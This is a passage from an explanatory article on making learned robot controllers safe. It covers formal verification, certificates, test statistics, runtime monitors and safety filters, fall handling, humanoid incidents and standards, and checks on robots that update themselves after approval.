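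| Image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly |

The largest network has 500,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, but tools may not be able to verify a robot controller of that size, because the image problem concerns small changes to one picture at a time, whereas the control tasks involve every state the system could be in. Another set of problems, for indoor robots, involves checking whether a network still recognizes an object after the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

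Cameras also make specifications hard to write, because "do not hit a person" does not correspond to any simple range of pixel values. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties people can express among the current challenges in verifying neural networks. In the taxiing problem, a second network avoids this difficulty by drawing the runway view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other visual changes. The tool can then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only views the second network can draw, so it may not cover snow on the runway.

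The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The problems and time limits were chosen to suit a competition, so the 94% is not an estimate of how many real controllers can be verified.

Verifiers are programs and can have faults too. Ladner and colleagues list one wrong or unsupported answer for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place, and 955 for an unfinished newcomer. The list does not include the second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organizers include problems with known answers to catch such errors, and eventually want every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

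Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds each result. The rounding would not matter for an elbow with a proven maximum of 75 and a limit of 90, but it could if the proven maximum were 89.99999.

### Following the robot through time

Each movement changes the robot's next input, so a bound on one command does not show where the robot will end up. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines two properties to check. The reach property requires every starting state to lead to a goal, and the avoid property requires the robot to stay out of unsafe states at every step.

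Suppose the two-neuron controller acts ten times a second and the elbow starts between 50° and 60° from its target. Each new gap is then the old gap minus a tenth of the speed.

| Time (seconds) | Gap if the tool bounds gap and speed separately | Gap if the tool keeps them linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0° to 60.0° | 50.0° to 60.0° |
| 0.1 | 42.5° to 53.0° | 43.0° to 52.5° |
| 0.2 | 35.4° to 46.4° | 36.4° to 45.4° |
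| 0.3 | 28.5° to 40.1° | 30.0° to 38.6° |

The separate calculation pairs the largest gap with the lowest speed, although a large gap always produces a high speed. Its range therefore widens from 10° to 11.6°, while the true range narrows to 8.6°. Over many steps, the calculated range may grow to include unsafe states that the robot can't reach, in which case the tool fails to verify a safe controller.

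Akinwande and colleagues designed their method to keep these links across time steps. It encloses the robot's equations of motion between flat surfaces, so the same straight-line calculation can run through both the controller and the equations. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either the range of states or the cases of a neuron. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but say that current tools cannot handle the network sizes and dynamics of practical autonomous systems.

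*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons. The analysis also gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each of a small drone's six variables into ten ranges gives a million combinations. A Unitree G1 has 29 joints, so its state includes at least 58 numbers (an angle and a speed for each joint), and the same division gives 10⁵⁸ combinations. Good tools don't use a uniform grid like this, but the computation they need still grows in the same way.

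Engineers can avoid this problem by verifying only part of the system. The same 2025 paper leaves a motion planner with millions of neurons unverified and adds a small controller that keeps the robot near the planned path. Engineers can verify the controller and calculate how far the robot may stray from the path. They then need to check that the space within that distance of each path is clear, but they don't need to know how the planner chose the path.

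### Proving stability and safety with certificates

A certificate is a function used to prove something about a robot's whole future by checking a condition at each state. A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases whenever the robot moves under its controller, so the robot must keep getting closer to the target, as measured by the function.

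For the elbow, V = g² works. If the controller acts continuously, the gap shrinks at the commanded speed, so

rate of change of V = −2g × speed ≤ −2.5g²

Because the speed is at least 1.25g, as shown earlier, a gap of 60° falls below 1° within 3.3 seconds. The proof still holds under some kinds of error in the model. For example, if the motor ran at half the commanded speed, the gap would still close, but it could take up to 6.6 seconds.

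A barrier certificate proves that a robot never enters an unsafe state. Suppose a hand is moving towards a wall at *v* metres per second from a distance of *d* metres, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a suitable function is

B = d − v²/4

The hand is safe as long as B is not negative. Distance alone cannot certify safety, because a hand 1 cm from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. Engineers have to prove that the controller never lets B fall below zero. Braking at full strength whenever B reaches zero is enough to ensure this. But if the real brakes slow the hand by only 1.5 metres per second squared, a hand moving at 1 metre per second needs 33 cm to stop instead of 25 cm, and the proof no longer applies.

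*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) notes that a suitable certificate function for a neural controller can be difficult or impossible to derive by hand. Researchers therefore often train a second network to serve as the certificate, then use a verifier to check that it meets the conditions everywhere in a region. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the check rejects any certificate that doesn't meet the conditions.

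*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives the example of a neural controller for a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air. A solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for the controller throughout a region of the system's three state variables. In simulation, the ball settled at the desired height. The calculated region in which the Lyapunov function decreases was larger than the region the proof guaranteed, so the guarantee was conservative.

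The ball and the competition's drone are mathematical models. For the drone, a small neural network approximates the equations of motion to make verification easier, so a proof of stability applies to that approximation. To extend the proof to a physical drone, engineers would need a limit on how much the drone's motion can differ from the approximation, and measurements to support that limit.

### What failure-free trials show

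Engineers can also test the physical robot, which avoids the need for a model. Suppose it completes 2,000 independent trials without a failure. This does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of 2,000 successes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

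The 95% upper bound is about 0.15% per trial. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would end without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound.

Whether 0.15% is acceptable depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is one delivery, a robot that makes ten deliveries a day could fail as often as about once every two months. The 12-motor walker described earlier chooses a command about five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. If a trial is one of those decisions, the walker could fail up to about 27 times an hour. The test can't rule out a rate that high, though the true rate may be far lower.

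| Decisions without a failure | Testing time at five decisions a second | Failures the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.7 minutes | 27 an hour |
| 54,000 | 3 hours | 1 an hour |
| 540 million | 3.4 years | 1 in 10,000 hours |

A hundred robots could complete the longest test in about two weeks. But they would share the same software and probably the same oversights by their designers, so engineers would have to vary the test conditions as well as add robots.

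This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that the robot stays the same. Consecutive decisions are not independent, because all 2,000 decisions in 6.7 minutes of walking may involve the same floor, the same battery charge and nobody in the way. If the robot slips only on wet tiles, 2,000 decisions on dry carpet count as closer to one trial than to 2,000.

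Conditions also change after testing. Motors wear out, customers put robots in places that testers did not think of, and people behave differently around a robot once they are used to it. If engineers retrain the controller after a failure, they can't drop the failure and keep the earlier successes, because the new controller has not completed any trials. Engineers also need a reliable way to notice failures, since a robot that brushes against someone without falling may pass a test that counts only falls.

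Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, and three million without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in a million trials. But this bound would apply only to the simulated robot, because a real robot can behave differently from its simulation, a difference known as the reality gap.

Some published results fit the assumptions better than a single long walk does. When Chen and colleagues tested their 2022 whole-arm model in simulation, 3 of the 95 paths it classified as collision-free hit the block. They sampled the tasks separately, so the calculation is reasonable. The observed failure rate is 3.2%, but with so few trials the 95% upper bound is about 8%, so the true rate could be more than twice the observed one.

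### From an average error to a collision margin

If a robot plans with a learned self-model, the third question, whether the model matches the robot, applies to the self-model too. The whole-arm model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, but this is an average. Chen and colleagues measured the error with the Chamfer distance, which takes points on the predicted and measured surfaces and averages the distance from each to the nearest point on the other surface. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.5 cm over 99% of an arm's surface and by 20 cm over the other 1%, where someone has attached a tool. The average error is only 0.7 cm, but the robot could hit someone standing near the tool.

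To prevent collisions, engineers need a limit on the largest error. If the predicted distance to a person is never wrong by more than 3 cm, a robot that must stay 10 cm away should require a predicted distance of at least 13 cm. Other errors add to this. An invented example for a hand and a person that approach each other at up to 50 cm per second, with a check every 0.02 seconds, gives:

| Part of the margin | Distance |
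|---|---|
| Distance that people want | 10 cm |
| Largest error of the self-model | 3 cm |
| Largest error in the person's measured position | 2 cm |
| Parts of the person's body between the checked points | 1 cm |
| Movement between two checks | 1 cm |
| Required predicted distance | 17 cm |

The robot should apply this rule to the smallest predicted distance, not to the total that the 2022 planner used. With a large margin, the robot would have to reject some paths that leave people as much space as they want. For example, an arm 10 cm thick that passes midway between two people 40 cm apart leaves 15 cm on each side, which is too little for the rule but more than the 10 cm people want.

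Justifying the 3 cm is the difficult part, and formal tools can help with some of it. The whole-arm network has seven inputs, three for a point in space and four for the joint angles. Its weights take up 1.1 MB, or roughly 275,000 four-byte numbers, and it uses sine functions, which α,β-CROWN supports, so it seems small enough to try verifying. A tool might prove that the predicted distance stays above 17 cm throughout a range of movements, but it can't prove that the prediction is correct, because that depends on the physical arm, which the tool can't analyse as a formula.

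Engineers would have to compare the model with the arm in many postures and establish a limit on how much the error could change between them. Turning the shoulder of the two-joint arm by 1° moves the hand by up to 1.2 cm, so measurements every 2° might be close enough. If both joints can turn in a full circle, this requires 180² = 32,400 postures. At 8 seconds each, the time Chen and colleagues needed, the measurements would take three days. Four joints would require about a billion postures and more than 260 years.

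The measurements must also be accurate. Chen and colleagues describe their physical scans as very noisy because of errors in the depth cameras and their calibration. The difference between the model and a scan therefore reflects errors in the scan as well as any errors in the model.

Chen and Tan argue that a self-model used for control needs an independent physical reference, because the model's own measures can be misleading. A collision margin also needs to be larger than the measured median error. Their self-model's median error on a physical arm was 6.4 mm, so a margin of that size would be too small about half the time.

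They also tested a simulated arm on 200 randomly sampled reaching targets, and it came within 5 mm of every one. This limit on the largest observed error is more useful for setting a safety margin than an average error. By the earlier calculation, up to about 1.5% of targets from the same region could still have errors above 5 mm.

### What conformal prediction can add

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a stated chance of being large enough. It works with any self-model, and does not require the errors to follow a particular statistical distribution:

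1. Put the robot in *n* postures that played no part in training the model.
2. For each posture, record the largest error anywhere on the body.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 95% guarantee, use the error in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 postures, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that margin is 2.4 cm, the largest error in a new posture has at least a 95% chance of being 2.4 cm or less. Chen and colleagues set aside 5% of their physical data for testing, or about 394 postures. That is enough for a 99% guarantee, with the 392nd smallest error as the margin. A 99.9% guarantee would need at least 999 postures.

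The guarantee requires the new posture and the earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* notes that data from robots under feedback control often break this assumption, because each state depends on the previous ones. Damage to the robot breaks it completely, and a planner can break it too. Engineers may measure errors in random postures, but a planner looks for postures that the model rates as safe, and some of these get that rating because the model is wrong.

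Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over postures. The margin could be large enough in every posture with the arm folded and too small in most postures with the arm stretched out towards a person. A movement also passes through many postures. If the error has a 1% chance of exceeding the margin in each of 100 postures, it will do so in one of them on average. Engineers can instead treat a whole movement as one trial and record its largest error, but they then need hundreds of movements rather than hundreds of postures.

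Conformal prediction can replace an arbitrary margin with one based on evidence, but it does not bound the worst-case error. With a 95% guarantee, the error can exceed the margin in one posture out of 20, and the method does not limit by how much.

### Can people check a self-model by looking at it?

The team behind the four-legged robot of 2006 wrote that a neural network would make their results harder to validate, because people can judge an explicit model by eye. Chen and colleagues seemed to contradict this in 2022 when they wrote that their neural self-model can show people the robot's "internal belief" about its body, and that an observer can see at once which part does not match.

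Both claims are reasonable because they concern different kinds of prediction. The 2022 network's predictions describe the body's surface, so software can draw them. The 2006 team was considering a network that predicted only tilt, and nobody could have spotted a misplaced leg from a list of tilts.

A drawing is good for finding large mistakes, such as the stuck joint and the added stick in the 2022 damage tests, but a person would probably not notice from it alone that a forearm was 3 cm too short. With an explicit model, a technician could read the forearm's length and check it with a ruler.

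Each drawing also shows only one posture and takes about 2.4 seconds to produce. In that time, a hand moving at 50 cm per second travels 1.2 metres. People can therefore use drawings to check a plan before the arm moves, but not to supervise a fast movement. Even a correct drawing does not show that the planner uses the model properly.

Explicit models have a similar weakness. A picture of the 2006 robot's model would show a leg in the wrong place, but not an error in the friction under the foot.

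The most useful inspection would compare the drawing of the robot's self-model with measurements of the robot in the postures it is about to use, especially those close to people. If the robot retrained its self-model after damage, engineers would have to measure the errors again before relying on a collision margin.

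## Keeping a learned robot safe while it runs

A proof made before use holds only while the robot and its surroundings match the engineers' description. Other safeguards check the robot's state and commands many times a second while it runs, and they don't require anyone to understand the learned controller.

### A monitor and a trusted fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues developed one such arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

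- an untrusted controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network
- a trusted fallback that only has to keep the robot safe, and is simple enough to verify
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the motors

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller moves a robot's hand towards a wall at up to 1 metre per second. As in the earlier braking example, the fallback needs 25 cm to stop the hand from that speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the hand can travel another 10 cm before the next check, so the monitor must switch when the hand is 35 cm from the wall. With 50 checks a second, that distance falls to 27 cm.

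Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the network. A very bad network would make the hand stop constantly, but it would still not hit the wall. This assumes that the brakes, the distance sensor and the speed limit work as described.

The fallback is the difficult part for a walking robot. An arm can brake and stay where it is, but a humanoid that freezes mid-stride falls over. It has to take another step or two before it stops, and a controller that can do this reliably may be too complicated to verify.

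### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter makes only the correction, and many filters calculate it with a control barrier function. Like the barrier certificate described earlier, this is a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is negative only in unsafe states. To keep h(x) at or above zero, the filter requires

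rate of change of h ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. If the robot always uses the full allowance, then

h(t) = h(0) · exp(−αt)

which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any other permitted movement keeps h at least this high, so a robot that starts in a safe state remains in one.

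For a round robot driving towards a wall, h = x − r, where x is the distance from its centre to the wall and r is its radius. If it approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α (x − r)

Suppose the radius is 30 cm, α is 2 per second, and the learned controller commands 100 cm per second straight at the wall. When the gap is 100 cm, the limit is 200 cm per second, so the filter doesn't change the command. The filter starts to slow the robot when the gap shrinks to 50 cm. The limit is 50 cm per second at a gap of 25 cm, 10 cm per second at 5 cm, and zero at the wall.

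Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a formula for the smallest sufficient change to a velocity command. Let a be the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and let b = −αh. If a · command is less than b, then

safe command = command + (b − a · command) a / |a|²

Otherwise the command stays as it is. Suppose the robot is 25 cm from the wall and the controller commands 100 cm per second towards it and 50 cm per second along it. The formula halves the speed towards the wall to 50 cm per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot slides past instead of stopping.

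This version of the filter assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the limit in the example, the robot has to slow down at up to 2 metres per second squared. With brakes weaker than 1 metre per second squared, it would hit the wall even though every filtered command was correct. The barrier function d − v²/4 from the earlier braking example avoids this problem by including the speed.

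The filter also has to act often enough. At 50 corrections a second and with α at 2, the robot can close at most 4% of the remaining gap to the wall before the next correction. With α at 60, it could close 120% of the gap and hit the wall. Yang and colleagues prove that the continuous rule carries over to a simulator that moves in small steps, apart from an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. They suggest steps of a hundredth of a second or less.

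### The same wall with a body model that is 5 cm wrong

Now suppose the robot's real radius is 35 cm, because someone fitted a bumper or its self-model is wrong, but the filter still uses 30 cm.

| Gap according to the model | Speed the filter allows | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 100 cm/s | 45 cm |
| 25 cm | 50 cm/s | 20 cm |
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 5 cm |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 0 (contact) |

The robot hits the wall at 10 cm per second. The filter calculates that the robot still has 5 cm to spare, so no alarm goes off. Because the wall stops the robot, the calculated gap stays at 5 cm, and the filter keeps letting the motors push.

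The speed at contact is α times the error. If α were 10 instead of 2, a robot commanded at the same speed would brake later and hit the wall at 50 cm per second. Raising α therefore makes the robot less cautious and an error in its body model more dangerous.

The usual remedy is to subtract a margin, as in the earlier collision example, so that h = x − r − 5 cm. If damage makes the margin too small, the filter can't detect this from its body model, so the robot needs evidence from another source, such as a touch sensor on the bumper.

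### Building the constraint into training

A filter that runs on the robot needs a good estimate of the robot's position at every moment, and a humanoid's estimates are noisy. If the policy never learns the constraint, the filter may also have to correct it constantly. Yang and colleagues therefore use the filter while training the policy in simulation. The policy proposes a command, the filter corrects it, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version. Training also adds this term to the reward:

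min(a · command − b, 0) + exp(−|command − safe command|² / σ²) − 1

Here σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the size of the correction. The whole term is zero when the filter has nothing to correct and negative otherwise, so the policy learns to propose commands that need no correction.

The first test used a simulated disc that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

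| Training | Filter also on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection. The filter had prevented mistakes during training, so training did little to teach the policy to avoid them. Using the filter along with the reward term made almost no difference in these tests (92.7% against 91.9%). It helped more when the researchers disturbed the disc's motion at random (91.7% against 87.6%).

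Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a strong reason to keep it on any robot that can run it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a way to run robots safely without a filter. Their proof covers only filtered commands, so it does not apply to a policy running without the filter.

They then trained policies for the 12 leg joints of the Unitree G1 humanoid, using 4,096 simulated copies of the robot. For obstacles, h is the distance to the nearest one minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. The physical robot located obstacles with a depth camera and walked around them even when its velocity command would have taken it straight into them. For stairs, h is the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high without any view of the stairs, but with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its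 feet and stumbled.

These physical tests are demonstrations and have no success rates to compare with the disc's. The obstacle barrier also treats the robot's radius as fixed, so carrying a wide box in its arms would cause the same error as the bumper in the wall example.

### Exploring without causing harm

Simulated robots can make mistakes safely, but robots that learn about their own bodies often have to experiment physically. Many start with motor babbling, or random movement, which is hazardous. If the two-joint arm turns its shoulder at 90° per second with the elbow straight, its hand moves at 1.1 metres per second. Random commands can send the hand anywhere within 70 cm of the shoulder, including through the space where someone is standing. A safety filter gives the least protection at this stage because it relies on a body model that is not yet accurate.

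Damage creates the same problem. When the 12-motor walker relearned a model of its body by moving at random, Hu and colleagues relied on its gait program to prevent hazardous actions. But a movement that is safe on four working legs may tip over a robot with a broken leg.

Recovery by trial and error is risky too. The six-legged robot that searched its stored gaits needed about eight trials, and it could have fallen or lurched sideways in any of them. Its formula for choosing the next gait gave a bonus for uncertainty about how well a gait would work, but did not account for danger.

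Safe exploration treats uncertainty as a reason not to try something. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a Gaussian process, the same statistical method as the gait search. In a simplified version, the robot starts with a setting that people know to be safe, and tries a new one only if

μ(x) − 2σ(x) ≥ 0

where μ is the estimated safety margin and σ is the uncertainty of the estimate.

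Suppose a damaged robot has to walk faster without tilting more than 20°. The safety margin is 20° minus the largest tilt during a trial. Before any trials, the software assumes a margin of 0° with an uncertainty of 12° at every speed. It uses the similarity formula from the gait search, with s equal to ten times the difference in speed in metres per second. The table shows the pessimistic estimate μ − 2σ after each trial.

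| Walking speed | After a trial at 0.10 m/s (margin 12°) | After another at 0.15 m/s (margin 10°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 4.8° | Already tried |
| 0.20 m/s | −2.0° | 3.8° |
| 0.25 m/s | −7.8° | −3.3° |

After the first trial, the robot may try 0.15 but not 0.20, even though its best estimate of the margin at 0.20 is a comfortable 10.3°. After the second trial, it may also try 0.20.

The method assumes that similar settings have similar margins. A cracked leg that holds at 0.19 metres per second and gives way at 0.20 would violate this assumption. The robot also needs a safe setting to start from, which it may not have just after an accident. Yang and colleagues vary the conditions in simulation instead, noting that Gaussian processes and similar ways of handling uncertainty add considerable complexity and computation.

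During motor babbling, the most dependable protection is probably physical: an empty area larger than the robot's reach, low speeds, and motors too weak to injure anyone.

### Using a self-model to detect faults

A self-model can also serve as a monitor. Hu and colleagues' walking robot detected its broken leg by comparing the movement one network predicted with the movement another estimated from camera images. They propose using the difference to trigger an alarm or start relearning, but they don't give a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

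Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Suppose the difference is normally distributed around 0 cm in a healthy robot and around 3 cm in a damaged one, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in both. Also suppose the software makes five comparisons a second, as the walker did.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance that one comparison misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 410 an hour | 16% |
| 3 cm | 24 an hour | 50% |
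| 4 cm | About one every 2 hours | 84% |
| 2 cm, average of five comparisons | About one every 3 days | 1% |

Averaging makes the monitor much better on both counts but delays the alarm by up to a second. That delay is acceptable for a bent arm but too long for a toppling robot.

The calculation also assumes each error is independent of the last. On a slippery floor, a healthy robot may move less than predicted for many steps in a row, and averaging won't remove that error. Hu and colleagues' walking robot kept going on a carpet littered with slippery scraps of paper, but a monitor with a low threshold might have reported a fault there. The alarm shows that a prediction failed, but the cause could be the leg, the floor or the camera.

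The walker's two networks had nearly the same structure, learned from the same simulated data, and used the same camera. An error they share would affect both the prediction and the measurement, so the difference between them could stay small even when both were wrong. A motion sensor independent of the camera would be a better check.

### Why cutting the power is not enough

An emergency stop on a factory arm can cut power to the motors, and brakes then hold the joints in place, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said that if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you". If most of the weight is a metre above the ground, it lands at about 4.4 metres per second, the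 same speed as if it had been dropped from that height.

A safer stop would cut the power only after the robot has stepped into a stable stance and lowered itself. This relies on the battery, computer, motors and balance controller. It can stop a working robot that is doing the wrong thing, but it may fail if one of those parts has failed.

Manufacturers have tried other solutions. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that the company's 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and otherwise collapses onto itself, like an imploding building. Dexmate puts its robots on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom, so they don't have to balance.

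The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. The committee draft, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Loss of power is therefore a hazard under the draft, although cutting power is the normal way to make most machines safe. ISO's public summary doesn't specify how these robots should stop.

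The definition covers robots with any number of legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, said the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that the project to write the standard won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and that plans call for publication around May 2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that a project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026.

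The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For homes and other non-industrial settings, ISO refers to existing standards such as ISO 13482, on service robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. The Robot Report describes a framework from a study group that wants standards bodies to develop ways to measure stability, test methods, and rules for how a robot responds to a fall.

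### Reducing the damage from a fall

A robot that can't avoid a fall can still influence how it lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two learned components to a G1's ordinary walking controller. A small network monitors the robot's tilt, rotation and joints 50 times a second. When it predicts an unavoidable fall, it hands control to a second policy that has learned to fall with less damage. This resembles Simplex, except that the monitor and the fallback are also neural networks, so neither is simple enough to trust on inspection.

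To train the monitor, the team simulated 81,920 falls caused by pushes, slips, trips, delays, sensor errors and changes to the robot's body. There is no exact moment when a stumble becomes a fall, so they labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and usually ignored the part in between. The length of the part labelled as falling determines the balance between false alarms and warning time.

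| Part labelled as falling | Safe states classified as falling | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Whole last third | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

At 50 checks a second, even a 0.06% error rate means 108 wrong classifications an hour, and a single one could make a walking robot drop to the floor. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the recordings came from robots that were already in trouble. Meng and colleagues report no false alarms when they pushed the physical robot, but don't say how many times they pushed it.

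The falling policy learned from penalties for impact forces and overloaded joints. A force on the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as one on the shins or shoulders, and a force on the torso counted half as much as one on the shins. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, Meng and colleagues compared the policy with the ordinary walking controller and with a damping mode, in which the joints only resist movement.

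| | Walking controller | Damping mode | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force (newtons) | 4,036 | 3,138 | 1,279 |
| Peak joint torque (newton-metres) | 613 | 304 | 132 |
| Contact with head, hands or other protected parts | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

In the paper's main results, SafeFall cuts contact force by 68.3% and joint torque by 78.4% compared with a controller that keeps trying to walk while the robot hits the ground. Compared with damping, a more realistic alternative, the cuts are 59% and 57%. These force and torque reductions come only from simulation. On the physical robot, the team measured peak impulse (force multiplied by time), which was 22.1% lower than with damping, similar to the 18% reduction in simulation.

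SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. It also protects the robot rather than the people around it, because its penalties reflect the cost and importance of the robot's parts and none concerns hitting a person. The policy learned to stretch out the robot's arms and sometimes to turn its waist by 180°, either of which could injure someone who steps in to catch it. A warning of 0.41 seconds gives that person almost no time to move away.

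*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) uses a single policy to prevent falls, soften them and get up again. The robot doesn't have to switch between controllers, but engineers have no separate monitor to test.

Getting up can also be dangerous. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a video in which a G1 fell during a show in China, thrashed its limbs and hit a man who had tried to catch it. A man who says he works for another robot maker blamed a policy trained to stand up no matter what. That would fit the scoring problems described earlier, but it is his opinion, not the result of an investigation.

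### A child kicked at a show

The best-documented recent injury involved a G1 performing at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. In a video that spread in June 2026, the robot kicks a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), citing Shanghai Daily, reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff were slow to react. Mint, which also mentions the incident, reports that humanoid makers say they know of nobody their robots have seriously injured or killed.

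The reports do not establish whether the kick was learned, programmed or controlled remotely, so the incident is not evidence that a learned controller failed. A filter that kept the legs still whenever someone was within reach would have blocked the kick in any of these cases, provided the robot detected the boy and had an accurate model of its own reach. An operator with a stop button would have had only a fraction of a second to react, and cutting the power mid-kick could have dropped the robot on him.

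Physical separation is simpler and does not rely on the robot's software. Humanoids made by Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at one car-parts factory, according to Mint.

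## Robots that keep changing after approval

Approval applies to the machine as tested. A drill press that passes inspection in January works the same way in June, apart from wear, so the January results are still good evidence about it. But a robot that revises its body model or walking policy may run different software from one day to the next.

Testing has to start again after each update, as it does when engineers retrain a controller. At 30 seconds a trial, 2,000 trials take almost 17 hours, so a robot that updated itself every night would spend most of each day in testing. Robots in a fleet would also stop being copies of one another. If a hundred robots each learned in a different building, a test of one would be weak evidence about the rest.

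The alternative is to approve the process of change: which parts of itself a robot may alter, and what evidence it needs first.

### What counts as self-evolution

Nguyen and colleagues propose a framework for this in their September 2026 survey. They describe a deployed humanoid by a list of five parts, which they call its state:

s = (π, Φ, M, W, B)

| Symbol | Part | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
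| π | Policy | The rules for choosing movements |
| Φ | Perception | Software that turns sensor readings into estimates of the robot's situation |
| M | Memory | Stored skills, past experience and learned world models |
| W | Workflow | The way the robot divides a task into steps and plans them |
| B | Body | Calibration, morphology, and the condition of sensors and motors, as recorded in software |

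A self-model belongs to B. An update operator, E, turns the present state into the next one:

s(τ+1) = E(s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ))

Here τ counts updates, e is the experience the robot has collected, and θ stands for the settings of the update method, such as how quickly it learns. Between updates, which may be hours or months apart, the state stays fixed and the robot simply acts. The settings can change as well, under a slower rule:

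θ(τ+1) = F(θ(τ), e(τ))

This second equation complicates approval because the robot can retune the updating method after inspectors have approved it. The inspectors therefore have to either approve the retuning rule too or require that θ stay fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it meets three criteria:

1. It is experience-driven, which means that it comes from the robot's own movements, data it generated, or human feedback, and addresses a specific weakness.
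2. It is persistent, so it changes the robot's state and not just its behaviour for the moment.
3. It is autonomous, in that the robot has some mechanism for starting its own exploration, reflection or reconfiguration.

The adaptive walking policies described earlier do not count as self-evolving, because their weights stay fixed. A robot that detects failures in its predictions and relearns its self-model does count. It is less clear whether updates that engineers prepare and send out count. The survey classes changes triggered only by outside data and control as "passive" self-evolution, which is somewhat at odds with the requirement of autonomy.

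Robots that improve in this way exist but are at an early stage. One system in the survey, EVOLVE-VLA, lets a robot's policy keep practising after deployment, using a trained network to estimate its progress. It succeeded in 20.8% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0% for a conventionally trained version. Many recent systems change small add-on modules, text prompts or reward code instead of the main network's weights, which makes the changes easier to test, inspect and undo.

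### Five checks on an update

Nguyen and colleagues propose five checks. They drew four of them from existing research and added the one on safety-critical skills themselves:

1. Limited step size (a "trust region"). Each update may change the robot only slightly, so that people can notice and reverse a bad one.
2. Testing in a model. The updated robot has to perform acceptably in a physics simulator or a learned world model before the physical robot uses the update.
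3. No loss of safety-critical skills ("monotonicity"). The update must not make the robot worse at anything on a protected list.
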